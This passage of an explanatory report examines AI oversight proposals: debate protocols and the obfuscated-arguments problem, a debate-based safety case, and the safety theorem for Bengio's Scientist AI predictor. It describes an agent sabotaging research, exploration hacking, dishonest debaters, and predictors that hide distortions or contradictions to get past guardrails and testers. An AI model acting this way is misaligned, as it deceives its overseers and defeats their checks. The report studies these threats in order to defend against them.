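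This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average across questions. Each side's honest strategy also works whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy depends on which prover it faces, which makes training harder.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it questions a human judge without being able to inspect the judge's reasoning. If every split in a tree with d levels has a parameter of at least ρ and the claims at the bottom are all different, reaching the right verdict 95% of the time takes at least 0.9 × ρ^d human judgments. That is 58 for the three-level drug example and more than 940,000 for the logic tree, almost as many as checking every leaf would take.

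So the logic tree is as hard to check as it looks, unless the judge has some other information. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring robust computations. If changing 1% of the judgments can never alter a result, its parameter is at most 100 when a single step combines them all. Li and colleagues see two other possible approaches. One is to use the fact that the opponent can solve the same problems as the first debater, and the other is to learn more about how human judgments work than we can from the answers alone.

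### Is the original problem solved?

Barnes doesn't think so. Commenting in 2025 on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and called the paper's title a bit misleading. According to Barnes, the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting both obfuscated arguments and long, fragile honest ones, so the difficulty was always telling them apart.

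The theorems' soundness guarantee protects the judge from false answers, but their guarantee for true answers covers only those with a stable argument. Barnes thought the earlier definition of stability ruled out any argument whose errors add up, such as a proof in which every step must be right. The corrected definition allows such arguments but gives them a larger parameter. A proof whose 1,000 steps must all hold has a parameter of 1,000, even if the prover splits it only once.

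Barnes saw two reasons to hope that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice. They may be hard to construct for most false claims, or most things the debaters know may also have a short, stable argument. The honest debaters in the physics experiments, for instance, might have done better by offering several independent lines of evidence. But Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as an AI system that learns to translate a language from text in that language alone. The system may learn what a sentence means without having any short argument for that meaning.

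The other hope is a protocol that can test whether the debaters would notice a flaw if there were one. Researchers who worked on doubly-efficient debate tried something like this in 2024. For example, a dishonest debater might claim to know that a huge number has no factor in any of a hundred ranges. The opponent multiplies two primes to make a new number, then asks a fresh copy of the debater the same question about it. The opponent knows the factors, so it can expose a false answer.

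The trick works for factoring because it is easy to create a hard problem along with its solution. The researchers found other problems, based on cryptographic puzzles, for which nobody can do this efficiently. A reader pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know". The researchers replied that this answer would count as evidence only if the new problem were about as hard as the original, and that they didn't know how to define "about as hard" usefully.

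Irving agreed with Barnes that experiments were needed, and said that later studies had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, suggested one set of test questions. Two debaters see a textbook proof, and a judge who doesn't see it has to decide whether it uses a certain theorem. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It isn't clear what would count as independent evidence for such a judgment.

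Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how often stable arguments exist. They suggest that questions might fall into two groups. Mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, could come with proofs that a computer checks, and prover-estimator debate could handle claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A question that combines both kinds of claim, or that has only one good source of evidence, would remain difficult.

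### What would a safety case need?

Even a perfect debate protocol would be only one part of the argument that an AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what the rest might look like. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a sealed datacentre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back a paper.

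The company would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- Playing the game well means giving correct answers nearly all the time.
- The agent's error rate stays low once it is in use, because debate training continues.
- The few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

The first claim fails if the agent deliberately avoids strategies that would earn it more points, so that training doesn't reinforce them. An estimator might hold back a good objection it wanted to keep hidden. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. It is also unclear whether ordinary training would produce good debaters within a realistic time.

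For the second claim, they compare a debate to an imaginary process in which people judge every branch of every argument. The debate has to reach nearly the same result as this process, which requires solving obfuscation, and the remaining small differences must not matter, which requires stability. Their diagram of the safety case leaves the space for evidence of stability blank.

That process must itself usually reach the truth, and they identify a weakness in prover-estimator debate. A prover could use the same word with different meanings in different subclaims, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg". A person who saw only one subclaim would find nothing wrong. Cross-examination penalizes this kind of inconsistency but prover-estimator debate doesn't, and Buhl and colleagues hope that someone can combine the two.

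The human judgments can also be systematically wrong. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if people consistently rate pleasant-sounding claims as more probable. The prover could then choose subclaims on which people's answers contradict each other, and the estimator would lose points whether it agreed with the people or stayed consistent. Irving called this kind of bias "a big issue".

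Debate training limits how often the agent is wrong but doesn't determine which answers are wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their sketch to settings where serious harm would require many bad actions. They conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

### What does this mean for testing a predictor?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss coherence tests, so the following is an inference from their theorems. Every round of their protocol before the human check is a coherence test at a single junction. It compares the probability the estimator assigned to a claim with the probability implied by its answers about the claim's pieces. The estimator again corresponds to the predictor, and the prover is like an assistant whom the tester rewards for finding contradictions.

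Completeness helps the tester catch a predictor that lies about the main question. If the assistant knows the right answers to all the questions along the way, and those answers form a stable argument, the predictor will either contradict itself somewhere the assistant can find or fail the final human check.

Soundness protects an honest predictor, which can report uncertainty about which of ten steps is false without letting the assistant profit from it. But the same theorem limits what passing the test can show, because its proof constructs an estimator whose inconsistencies the assistant can't find often enough to earn much from them. The proof doesn't require all the estimator's answers to come from one probability distribution. When an assistant finds no contradictions, the predictor may be coherent, or its contradictions may be too hard for the assistant to find.

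The blackout tree shows how much the assistant's reward depends on what it knows. If no blackout is coming, a false alarm in either branch of a junction is enough to cause a false alarm for the whole, so the parameter is 2. With 20 levels, the starting reward is at most about one in 2.1 million. The predictor with the old transformer has a gap of 4 percentage points at the junction just above the transformer's route, where the stakes have risen to a half. An assistant that knew about the transformer could go straight to that junction and earn 0.02, more than 40,000 times the starting reward.

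An assistant who had to guess would reach that junction about once in 524,288 debates. Its average earnings from the gap would be less than a tenth of the starting reward. The rising stakes increase the reward for finding a deep contradiction without making it easier to find.

Unlike a pure coherence test, the protocol ends by comparing an answer with a person's judgment, so it could catch a predictor that had avoided contradicting itself by also changing its answer about the transformer. But nobody can yet judge a forecast that next year's blackout will start at the transformer. The tester would have to wait, or make the debate end with something people can check now, such as what the inspection report says. The assistant would also have to know that the report matters, and Irving's condition that the two sides be the same or similar models is one way to make that more likely.

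## What does hiding an inconsistency cost the predictor?

Training penalises a predictor for inaccurate answers, whether or not a tester ever sees them. The researchers who proposed Scientist AI argue that a predictor would therefore incur heavy penalties for maintaining a dangerous distortion, and that such a distortion is very unlikely to arise by accident. Their argument is strongest for harms that require thousands of unrelated errors. It is weaker if the predictor can divide a distortion into many tiny errors, or if one false belief produces all the errors.

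### How would Scientist AI learn?

Much of what people write is false or doubtful, so the designers would label the training data before using it. Suppose an electricity company says its old transformer is sound. The data would record that the company made this claim on a certain date, but would not treat the claim as a fact. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as facts. To explain why the company made the claim, the predictor would have to estimate, among other things, whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues expect this to teach the predictor about the world, not just what people tend to say.

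The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian reasoner's probabilities. The training penalty, or loss, is a weighted average of the penalties on individual questions, and a minimum share of the weight must go to questions about harm. The loss is zero only if the predictor matches the reasoner's probabilities on every question. Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly, but the predictor should get closer to them with more computation.

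Before anyone sees an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail, its answers would raise the odds of that harm by more than an acceptable total. Since the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, a dangerous predictor has to underestimate how much its answers raise those odds.

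The designers also ban any training signal that depends on the consequences of the predictor's answers. Suppose developers have saved two versions of a predictor, and one forecasts a bank run that then happens because the forecast makes customers panic. If the developers keep that version because of its better record, they are selecting a predictor for its influence on the world. The ban rules this out, along with selection based on consequences that the system only predicts. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, and developers may include the actual outcomes in the data for a later training run.

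Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the ban, which requires training to treat equally likely futures alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's published forecast affects which way it goes. Training that treats the two directions alike can't favour a predictor that steers the number towards 5 over one that steers it towards −5. But it can still favour one that steers the number towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves that target unchanged.

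### What would a hidden plan use up?

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a hidden agenda would carry a double penalty. A Bayesian reasoner halves a theory's initial probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the reasoner looked at any data. An elaborate plan would need far more than ten bits.

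The other penalty is lost accuracy. A neural network has a limited amount of computation, and predicting the world well could use all of it. If the network uses some for a long-term plan to take power, it has less for its predictions, and they get worse somewhere. Chemists face a similar shortage when they study large molecules, so they use rougher theories that give good enough answers with much less calculation than working directly from quantum physics.

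The length penalty applies to the theories about the world that the target averages over. It makes a hidden agenda in the target unlikely, but we can infer little from it about a network that misses its target. Limited computation does constrain the network itself, but only in proportion to the planning involved. Working out how to deceive thousands of people might take a lot of computation, while a habit of rating old equipment slightly too safe takes almost none. Bengio and colleagues say that this threat needs more research.

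### How unlikely are ten thousand errors?

The 2026 safety argument concerns harms that a predictor could cause only by making many errors that fit together. The argument doesn't depend on how much computation a plan would use.

In one illustration, Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to a large number of users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to influence each of them gradually, and the predictor would have to approve its replies at every critical point. With 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, that makes 10,000 errors. Suppose that 1% of predictors with a given loss would make any particular one of these errors, and that the errors are independent. The share that would make all of them is

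0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and warn that their theorem does not assume independence. The theorem uses the actual share of predictors that would be dangerous.

To state it, we sort predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

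probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. This holds because the share in every band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is too. Showing that R and C are small is harder, and nobody can compute either directly.

The argument that R is small is geometric. We can picture a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. Predictors with the same loss have arrows of about the same length, pointing in different directions. In the simplest case, every direction is equally likely. If 10,000 of a million questions are critical for safety, they then account for 1% of the total squared error on average. By a formula in the paper's appendix, the chance that they account for 5% or more is below 1 in 10^8,900.

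The argument that C is small relies on the ban. Training has no signal that points towards harm, so it could make dangerous predictors more common only if they happened to share some feature that training favours.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, made a similar argument about Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, random play finds a winning strategy with probability 10^−200. Yet Go programs often win, because their developers trained them to. The rarity of a behaviour is therefore little protection if training rewards it, so the safety argument also needs the ban.

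Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated that random settings would have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. Ordinary training still produced this model, even though its behaviour is far rarer among random settings than the chatbot's 10,000 errors would be.

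The theorem compares only predictors with the same loss, so applying it requires evidence about networks that already predict well. Bengio described the guarantee less carefully in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, as protection against anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do without incredible luck. Showing that a behaviour is rare among untrained networks doesn't provide that evidence, because training can produce behaviour they almost never show, such as writing a sensible paragraph.

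Scherlis and Belrose offer some indirect support for C being small. They found that networks that fit their training data but generalise badly took up less of the space of possible settings than networks that generalise well. If training produces equally accurate networks roughly in proportion to the space they take up, it won't favour rare dangerous ones, and C will be small. Scherlis and Belrose think the strictest version of this idea is probably false for real networks, but they consider weaker versions reasonable. Their study came out before the Scientist AI theorem and doesn't test it.

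### How small can each error be?

Scientist AI can also reach an answer through a chain of stated reasons, each with its own probability. Bengio and colleagues say that such a chain can't mislead "for free", but they don't calculate the penalty. A simple calculation, original to this report, gives an idea of its size.

Suppose the honest probability of a blackout is 5%, and the predictor reaches its answer by starting from a general rate and adjusting for n independent pieces of evidence. These adjustments are additive on the log-odds scale. To lower its answer to about 1%, the predictor must divide the odds by five, which takes a total distortion of D = ln 5, or about 1.61.

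Now suppose that training charges the square of each error. If the predictor divides the distortion equally, each adjustment is off by D/n, and the total penalty is

n × (D/n)² = D²/n.

An equal division is the cheapest, because squaring makes large errors disproportionately expensive.

| Pieces of evidence | Error in each (log-odds) | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 0.080 | 0.13 |
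| 100 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0026 |

The distortion always incurs some penalty, but the longer the chain, the smaller that penalty can be. This holds for any smooth penalty that is lowest at the right answer, because such a penalty grows at most roughly with the square of the error when the error is small.

A penalty equal to the absolute error, rather than its square, would total 1.61 however finely the predictor divided the distortion. But if developers scored forecasts of real events this way, they would reward wrong answers. For an event that happens 30% of the time, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is 0%. Developers could instead apply the penalty to gaps between the predictor's own answers, but most of it would then come from ordinary noise.

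Noise already hides the smaller distortions in the table. GPT-6.1 Sol's gaps in Potash's experiment varied by about 0.18 in log-odds, counting both rewording and lasting differences between questions. If each adjustment has an unintentional error of that size, noise adds 0.64 to the penalty for 20 adjustments and 32 for 1,000. A deliberate distortion that adds 0.0026 is too small to notice in the total.

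With this much noise, a long chain can also end up far off by chance. Independent errors of 0.18 in each of 20 adjustments typically combine to 0.8, so an honest predictor would understate its conclusion by 1.61 or more in about one chain in 45. With 1,000 adjustments, this would happen in 39% of chains.

One badly understated risk is therefore not unusual, and Bengio and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They limit their argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones. The probability that 10,000 unrelated chains of 20 adjustments would all be that wrong by chance is below 1 in 10^16,000.

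### What works against a small bias?

Training can include a direct question about the probability of a blackout as well as the chain. If the predictor answers 1%, the penalty for the error on that one question is about D², or 2.6, however many pieces of evidence there are. If it answers 5%, it contradicts its own chain. The requirement to give weight to questions about harm makes training more likely to include this kind of question.

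Nobody can look up the honest probability of a blackout next year. Training has to judge the direct answer partly by how well it fits the other answers, and an answer of 1% fits a slightly distorted chain perfectly. Training may then detect only the errors in the evidence, for which the penalty is D²/n. Known outcomes of similar events would help, though rare events give a weak signal. If the true frequency is 5%, the usual logarithmic score gives an average penalty of only about 0.04 per question for answering 1%.

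A tester can detect a constant bias by averaging many answers, as in the blackout tree, but detecting a bias of 0.0016 would take about 111,000 adjustments at this level of noise. A chain of 1,000 adjustments is far too short, so the tester could find the bias only if the same bias appeared in many chains.

The best reply is that nothing in training favours the distortion. A tiny penalty would do little to deter an agent that gained something by distorting its answers, but the predictor gains nothing, and even a small penalty always pushes it towards the honest answer.

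In a simple model, each adjustment depends on its own setting in the network. With a squared penalty, each correction shrinks an error by the same percentage, so tiny errors are no harder to remove than large ones. But each of 1,000 settings gets a correction only a fiftieth as often as each of 20 would. The distortion can survive if it happens to make some other answers more accurate, or if training stops too soon.

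### Can one false belief produce all the errors?

The figure of 10^−20,000 depends on the chatbot's 10,000 errors being independent. But a predictor with one false belief, that people rarely take a chatbot's advice seriously, would underestimate the harm in every conversation without coordinating its answers. If 1% of equally accurate predictors hold this belief, and it is enough to get the harmful replies approved, then at least 1% of those predictors are dangerous.

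| Independent causes of the 10,000 errors | Share of predictors with all of them, at 1% each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 (one for each user) | 10^−200 |
| 10,000 (one for each reply) | 10^−20,000 |

The theorem still holds in all four cases, but in the first R is so large that the bound is of little use. The appendix to the 2026 paper acknowledges this problem, saying that dangerous predictors may stop being rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which networks with the same loss commonly differ. A false belief that affects thousands of answers could create such a direction.

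The theorem holds whether or not the predictor has a goal. Bengio and colleagues say they don't aim to cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. But a single honest mistake can produce errors that look coordinated, and their definition of a dangerous predictor depends only on how much its answers raise the odds of harm.

They expect a false belief of this kind to conflict with other data. Medical records, surveys and people's own accounts might all show that users do follow a chatbot's advice. The predictor would then fit that data badly, and its loss would rise.

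Training also corrects an error more easily when it has a single cause. In the simple model, if 1,000 adjustments depend on one setting, training on a question about any of them corrects them all. The bias then disappears about 1,000 times as fast as it would if each adjustment had its own setting. So a shared error is most likely to last where training includes few relevant questions or there is little evidence, as might be the case for a new kind of product. An honest predictor would be uncertain in such a case, and the guardrail should then withhold more answers, but the danger is that the predictor will be confident instead.

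### Does it cost more to be consistent?

We can use the blackout tree to compare the training penalty for a consistent falsehood with the penalty for one that leaves a contradiction. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over the routes, the honest probability is 5%, and the predictor outputs 1%. Suppose training weights all 2,097,151 questions equally and penalizes the squared error in log-odds.

| Where the answers become honest | Wrong answers | Average penalty | What a tester could find |
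|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the top | 1 | 0.000001 | One large gap at the top |
| Gradually, level by level | 1,048,575 | 0.019 | A gap of about 8% at every junction |
| Only at the routes | 1,048,575 | 1.3 | A fivefold gap at each of the 524,288 lowest junctions |
| Nowhere | 2,097,151 | 2.6 | No gaps |

Keeping a falsehood completely consistent costs the predictor more than 130 times as much as gradually returning to honesty. Training for accuracy may therefore correct only the answers for which there is plenty of data, which would turn a consistent falsehood into an inconsistent one that a tester could detect.

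With a single old transformer, consistency adds little to the average penalty. The penalty is about 0.0008 for the predictor that leaves a remote contradiction and about 0.0009 for the consistent one, which has one more wrong answer. Both are small because nearly all of the two million answers are right, even though some of the wrong ones are off by a factor of a million or more.

Giving extra weight to questions about harm can greatly increase the penalty for answering them falsely. If 1% of the training weight went to the question at the top of the tree, the penalty for the false answer there would be about 0.027, more than 30 times the penalty for all the wrong answers under equal weights. The designers would have to know that the question matters, which is easy for a city-wide blackout but much harder for one transformer among a million routes. They would also need a way to estimate the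 honest answer.

The amount of computation needed can vary considerably between predictors. A predictor that falsely believed the company had replaced the transformer could answer every question by ordinary reasoning from that belief. It would need no extra computation, but it would explain the inspection reports badly. A predictor that deliberately kept two stories would need extra computation to decide which one to use for each question, whereas one that contradicted itself by accident would not. The 2025 argument is about this kind of extra computation.

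### What is still missing?

Bengio and colleagues concede that they have only partly solved the problem of hidden knowledge. Scientist AI's explanations are written in ordinary language, so they can include only what the system can put into words. Its network might contain other information that never appears in them. In the worst case, a goal-seeking process inside the network could produce generally coherent explanations while steering the answers about safety.

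They reply that such a process would still have to either show up in the explanations or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, which should be rare. The size of R therefore matters even more. They argue that R is small but admit that they have not formally established this for any specific scenario.

In the 2025 talk, Bengio said that the system might withhold things it knows but would not lie when it was highly confident. This is also a claim about what happens with enough data and computation. The 2026 paper includes a similar fallback argument for readers who doubt that C is small. If more computation brings the predictor ever closer to its target, and the target is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor eventually becomes safe. The result doesn't establish how much computation is enough, and the predictor could still be dangerous before that point.

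Experiments could show that R or C is too large. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. If researchers found many, R could not be small. Bengio and colleagues also suggest checking whether researchers can tell which predictors are dangerous from signals that training responds to, such as the size and direction of its corrections. If so, training might favour those predictors by accident. A failed search would not prove that either number is small. Nobody appears to have published an experiment of either kind.

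A suitable system to test may not exist yet. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that work on Scientist AI was under way and that they were evaluating its components step by step. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the plan was to build a rough early version. He said the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to that version because it wouldn't meet all the conditions.

Published criticism has focused on other parts of the proposal. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post about the 2025 plan, argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting in the world, and that a system barred from acting would fall behind its competitors. It also warns that asking how to cure cancer could produce a plan that includes building an agent. These objections concern whether Scientist AI would be useful and safe to consult, and would apply even if all its probabilities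 were honest.

*AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable, but it treats Scientist AI as only one part of a larger system that also includes independent verification and controls on what the system can do.

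## Can a deeply buried inconsistency still change a decision that matters?

A deeply buried inconsistency can change a decision that matters if one side of the contradiction is an answer that someone acts on. How deeply it is buried matters less than how much of the risk it hides. Some theories of limited reasoning suggest that a contradiction nobody can find does little harm on average or in the long run, but their guarantees may not cover a choice that a city faces only once.

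### How much can one broken junction hide?

People who use a predictor usually compare one or two of its answers with a limit and rarely read two million. Suppose a city may postpone repairs to its grid only if the probability of a blackout next year is below 2%. The predictor's answer at the top of the blackout tree is 1%, so the city postpones the repairs. But the answers for the individual routes to a blackout add up to 5%, which would have ruled out the delay.

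To bring 5% below 2%, the predictor has to hide more than 3 percentage points. A single broken junction can hide at most the honest probability of the group that splits there, because the predictor's answer for that group can't go below zero.

| Level of the broken junction | Most it can hide if the danger is even | Most it can hide on the old transformer's route |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 points | 5 points |
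| 1 | 2.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 2 | 1.25 points | 4.25 points |
| 10 | 0.005 points | 4.001 points |
| 19 (just above the routes) | 0.00001 points | 4.000 points |

If the danger is spread evenly, a single broken junction can change the city's decision only if it is the top one, where a tester would look first. With the old transformer, any of the 20 junctions between the top and the transformer's route can change the decision.

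A contradiction's influence depends on the probability of the group where it occurs. Deep contradictions usually matter little because most deep groups are very improbable, but many of them together can matter. If danger is spread evenly across the groups, the predictor could get its risk estimate below 2% by hiding all the risk that lies in 615 of the 1,024 groups ten levels down.

A smaller inconsistency can change the decision when the honest probability is close to the threshold. If that probability were 2.1%, hiding slightly more than 0.1 percentage points would be enough to bring it below 2%, and one junction four levels down could do that.

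The amount of damage also matters. A route with a probability of one in 100,000 that would cost $250 billion has the same expected cost as a 5% chance of losing $50 million. A city that weighs costs as well as probabilities could make a serious mistake because of a gap far too small to affect the 2% rule.

These limits apply only to hidden risks, which must exist to be hidden. A predictor can report a false danger anywhere. One false answer of 4% for a harmless route, carried up to the top, would make the city pay for repairs it didn't need.

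When the predictor spreads the gap over every level, fixing any one junction does not change the decision. A city that adds up the 256 answers eight levels down gets 1.9% and still puts off the repairs. The 512 answers one level further down add up to 2.06%.

### Why might a contradiction that nobody can find be harmless?

A predictor with limited computing power may have to give up some coherence to be accurate. Perhaps we should ask only that nobody with similar limits can keep profiting from its mistakes.

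*Logical Induction* (2016) turns this idea into a definition. A reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for each of many logical statements and revises the prices every day, while a separate process proves more and more statements. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at those prices. Its holdings have a value for each way the statements could turn out that is consistent with what the process has proved so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if, over time, the highest of these values grows without limit and the lowest does not fall without limit. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

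*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states as its main theorem that for any such proving process, there are computable prices that meet the criterion. The reasoner can therefore be uncertain about a digit of π that it hasn't had time to work out.

One consequence is that every price eventually settles. Suppose a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60. The trader would never hold more than one share, so they would risk no more than 40 cents, and they would be $200 ahead after a thousand swings.

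*Logical Induction* is about statements that a computer can prove. For forecasts of events, *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposes a guarantee called decision calibration. The forecaster chooses a set of loss functions, which measure how bad each action is under each outcome, and a set of rules for turning a forecast into an action. The forecasts are decision-calibrated if, for every loss function and rule in these sets, the average loss calculated from the forecasts equals the actual average loss. Decision calibration is a form of outcome indistinguishability, the property behind the estimator in prover-estimator debate.

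*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives a related theorem about ordinary calibration, which requires, for example, that events given a probability of 1% happen 1% of the time. If forecasts are calibrated, people who know only the forecast can't do better than to act as if it were true. If forecasts aren't calibrated, the Calibration Decision Loss is the most anyone could lose by acting on them in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1.

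For example, suppose that repairs cost $1 million and reliably prevent a blackout that would cost $50 million. Repairs are then worthwhile when the probability of a blackout is above 2%. If a predictor gives a probability of 1% for a group of cities where the true rate is 5%, each city skips the repairs and saves $1 million but loses an average of $2.5 million to blackouts, leaving it $1.5 million worse off. On a scale where 0 means losing $50 million and 1 means losing nothing, that is a loss of 0.03. An error of 4 percentage points could not lose more than about 0.04 in any other decision on this scale, so the damage it can do is limited relative to the stakes.

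### What do these guarantees leave out?

The logical induction criterion allows any finite number of mistakes, because it rules out only those that a trader could go on exploiting forever. A trader who knew about the old transformer could buy a ticket on any blackout for 1 cent, sell a ticket on the transformer's route for 4 cents, and make a guaranteed profit of at least 3 cents. But this is one contradiction about one year, so the profit is limited and the criterion permits it. The criterion also sets no date by which any particular price must be right.

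Decision calibration can hold exactly even when some decisions are badly wrong. Suppose a predictor gives each of 1,000 cities a 1% chance of a blackout. The correct probability is 5% for the ten cities with an old transformer and about 0.96% for the other 990. The average is 1%, so the forecasts are calibrated, and the cities' average loss from putting off repairs is exactly what they expected. But each of the ten cities loses $1.5 million on average by following the forecast.

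*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* acknowledges that guarantees for individual cases are usually impossible without tools beyond machine learning. It also leaves out rules that use other information about a case, such as an inspection report. One of the ten cities might discover from such information that it is unusual.

The accuracy guarantee for Scientist AI has a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues define a failure as an answer that is confident when the ideal Bayesian answer isn't. At one setting of their definition, the predictor fails if it gives a probability below 2% when the ideal answer is above 4%, as in the blackout case. Under their assumptions, the share of people's questions that produce such failures approaches zero as training continues. But a few failures may remain after any finite amount of training, and we can't tell from the guarantee which questions they affect.

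Feedback is also slow for rare events. A city with a 5% chance of a blackout each year has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one, and its records would then seem to support the predictor's 1% estimate. If the harm is irreversible, the first useful feedback may come too late to prevent it.

The more basic problem is that a contradiction between the predictor's answers can do harm without anyone noticing it. An attacker would have to locate the transformer's junction to exploit it, but the city gets the false answer just by asking the obvious question, and the transformer can then fail.

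Financial derivatives can have a flaw that does more damage because buyers can't detect it. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010) summarises a result by Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge about a seller who bundles assets into derivatives and knows which assets are bad. The seller can concentrate the bad assets in a few derivatives. In a diagram that links each asset to the derivatives containing it, the bad assets and those few derivatives form an unusually dense patch.

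The loss in value from the bad assets is called the lemon cost. It grows more slowly than the number of bad assets if the buyer has unlimited time to look for the patch, but faster if the buyer has only realistic computing power. This result assumes that no fast method can tell a diagram with such a patch from a random one. Buyers who know about the risk can protect themselves by paying less for every derivative, including the sound ones.

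### Can many acceptable answers add up to a disaster?

A guardrail that checks answers one at a time may approve thousands of answers that are dangerous only in combination. Scientist AI's guardrail limits how much each answer may raise the odds of a harm, and a separate limit applies to the combined effect of all the answers released during a deployment. Bengio and colleagues point out that meeting the first limit every time doesn't guarantee meeting the second, which "must be checked or assumed" for each harm and each way of using the system.

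Suppose a harm has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring if the system releases nothing, and each answer raises the odds by 1%. If these increases compound, the risk grows quickly.

| Answers released | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.0101% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.027% |
| 500 | 145 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 68% |

This could happen even if the predictor estimated every effect honestly. The guardrail would compare the effect of giving each answer with the effect of withholding it, and would find a small difference each time.

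Bengio and colleagues suggest giving each answer a fixed share of the total limit, or keeping a running account of the risk used so far, but they leave the details to future work. Fixed shares are hard to enforce when there are many answers. If a deployment releases a million answers and is allowed to raise the odds by 10% in total, each answer's share is about one ten-millionth in log-odds. GPT-6.1 Sol's inconsistencies in Potash's experiment were typically around 0.18, almost two million times as large, so noise in the predictor's estimates would hide any difference between an acceptable and an unacceptable answer.

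The designers could also have the predictor directly estimate how much the whole deployment would raise the odds. Suppose it predicts that each of 1,000 answers would raise the odds by 1%, but that all of them together would raise the odds by only 10%. These estimates contradict each other if the effects multiply. But the effects might not multiply, since a thousand answers that explain the same fact may do no more harm than the first. The designers would therefore need to know how the effects combine to tell a contradiction from a reasonable estimate.

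### Do people correct contradictions when it pays to?

Prediction markets are a real example of linked probabilities, and people can make money by finding contradictions in them. On Polymarket, a YES share in an outcome pays $1 if the outcome happens, and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't. If a market lists every possible outcome and exactly one can happen, the prices of its YES shares should add up to $1.

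In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for violations in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. A trader can check a single market by adding up its prices. Of the 1,578 markets with several outcomes, 662 offered a guaranteed profit at some point.

Contradictions between markets are harder to find. One market might be on who will win a state and another on the margin, so a trader has to work out which combinations of outcomes are possible. A naive search of two markets with n and m outcomes takes on the order of 2^(n+m) comparisons. Saguillo and colleagues therefore compared only markets with the same topic and closing date. They reduced large markets to the four most traded outcomes and "anything else", then asked a language model which combinations were possible. Most of the pairs were political markets that closed on the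 day of the 2024 US election.

| Stage of the search | Pairs of election markets |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 46,360 |
| The language model called them dependent | 1,576 |
| An automatic check confirmed a suitable link | 374 |
| A manual check confirmed it | 13 |

Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made $39.6 million from all the contradictions they studied. The amounts they list for contradictions between markets add up to about $95,000, or 0.24% of the total. We would expect this if traders mostly took the profits that were easy to find, but there was also little to take between markets, where the typical opportunity was worth around $100 at most.

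The $39.6 million figure is doubtful. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) counted only trades they could connect to a specific way of collecting the profit, and got $291,424 for the same period. They left out gaps between the YES and NO prices of a single outcome, which account for more than a quarter of the $39.6 million. When they recorded live prices for a week, the YES and NO sides matched exactly except for 20 isolated errors in the data feed.

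Gebele and colleagues also show that traders can leave a contradiction in place even when it is easy to see. Suppose that A, B or C will win an election. A NO share in A and a NO share in B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 in cash and a YES share in C. Polymarket lets traders exchange the two NO shares for the cash and the YES share immediately, but it doesn't offer the reverse exchange. When the two NO shares cost more than $1 plus the price of the YES share, traders who want to profit from the difference usually have to tie up their money until the result is known.

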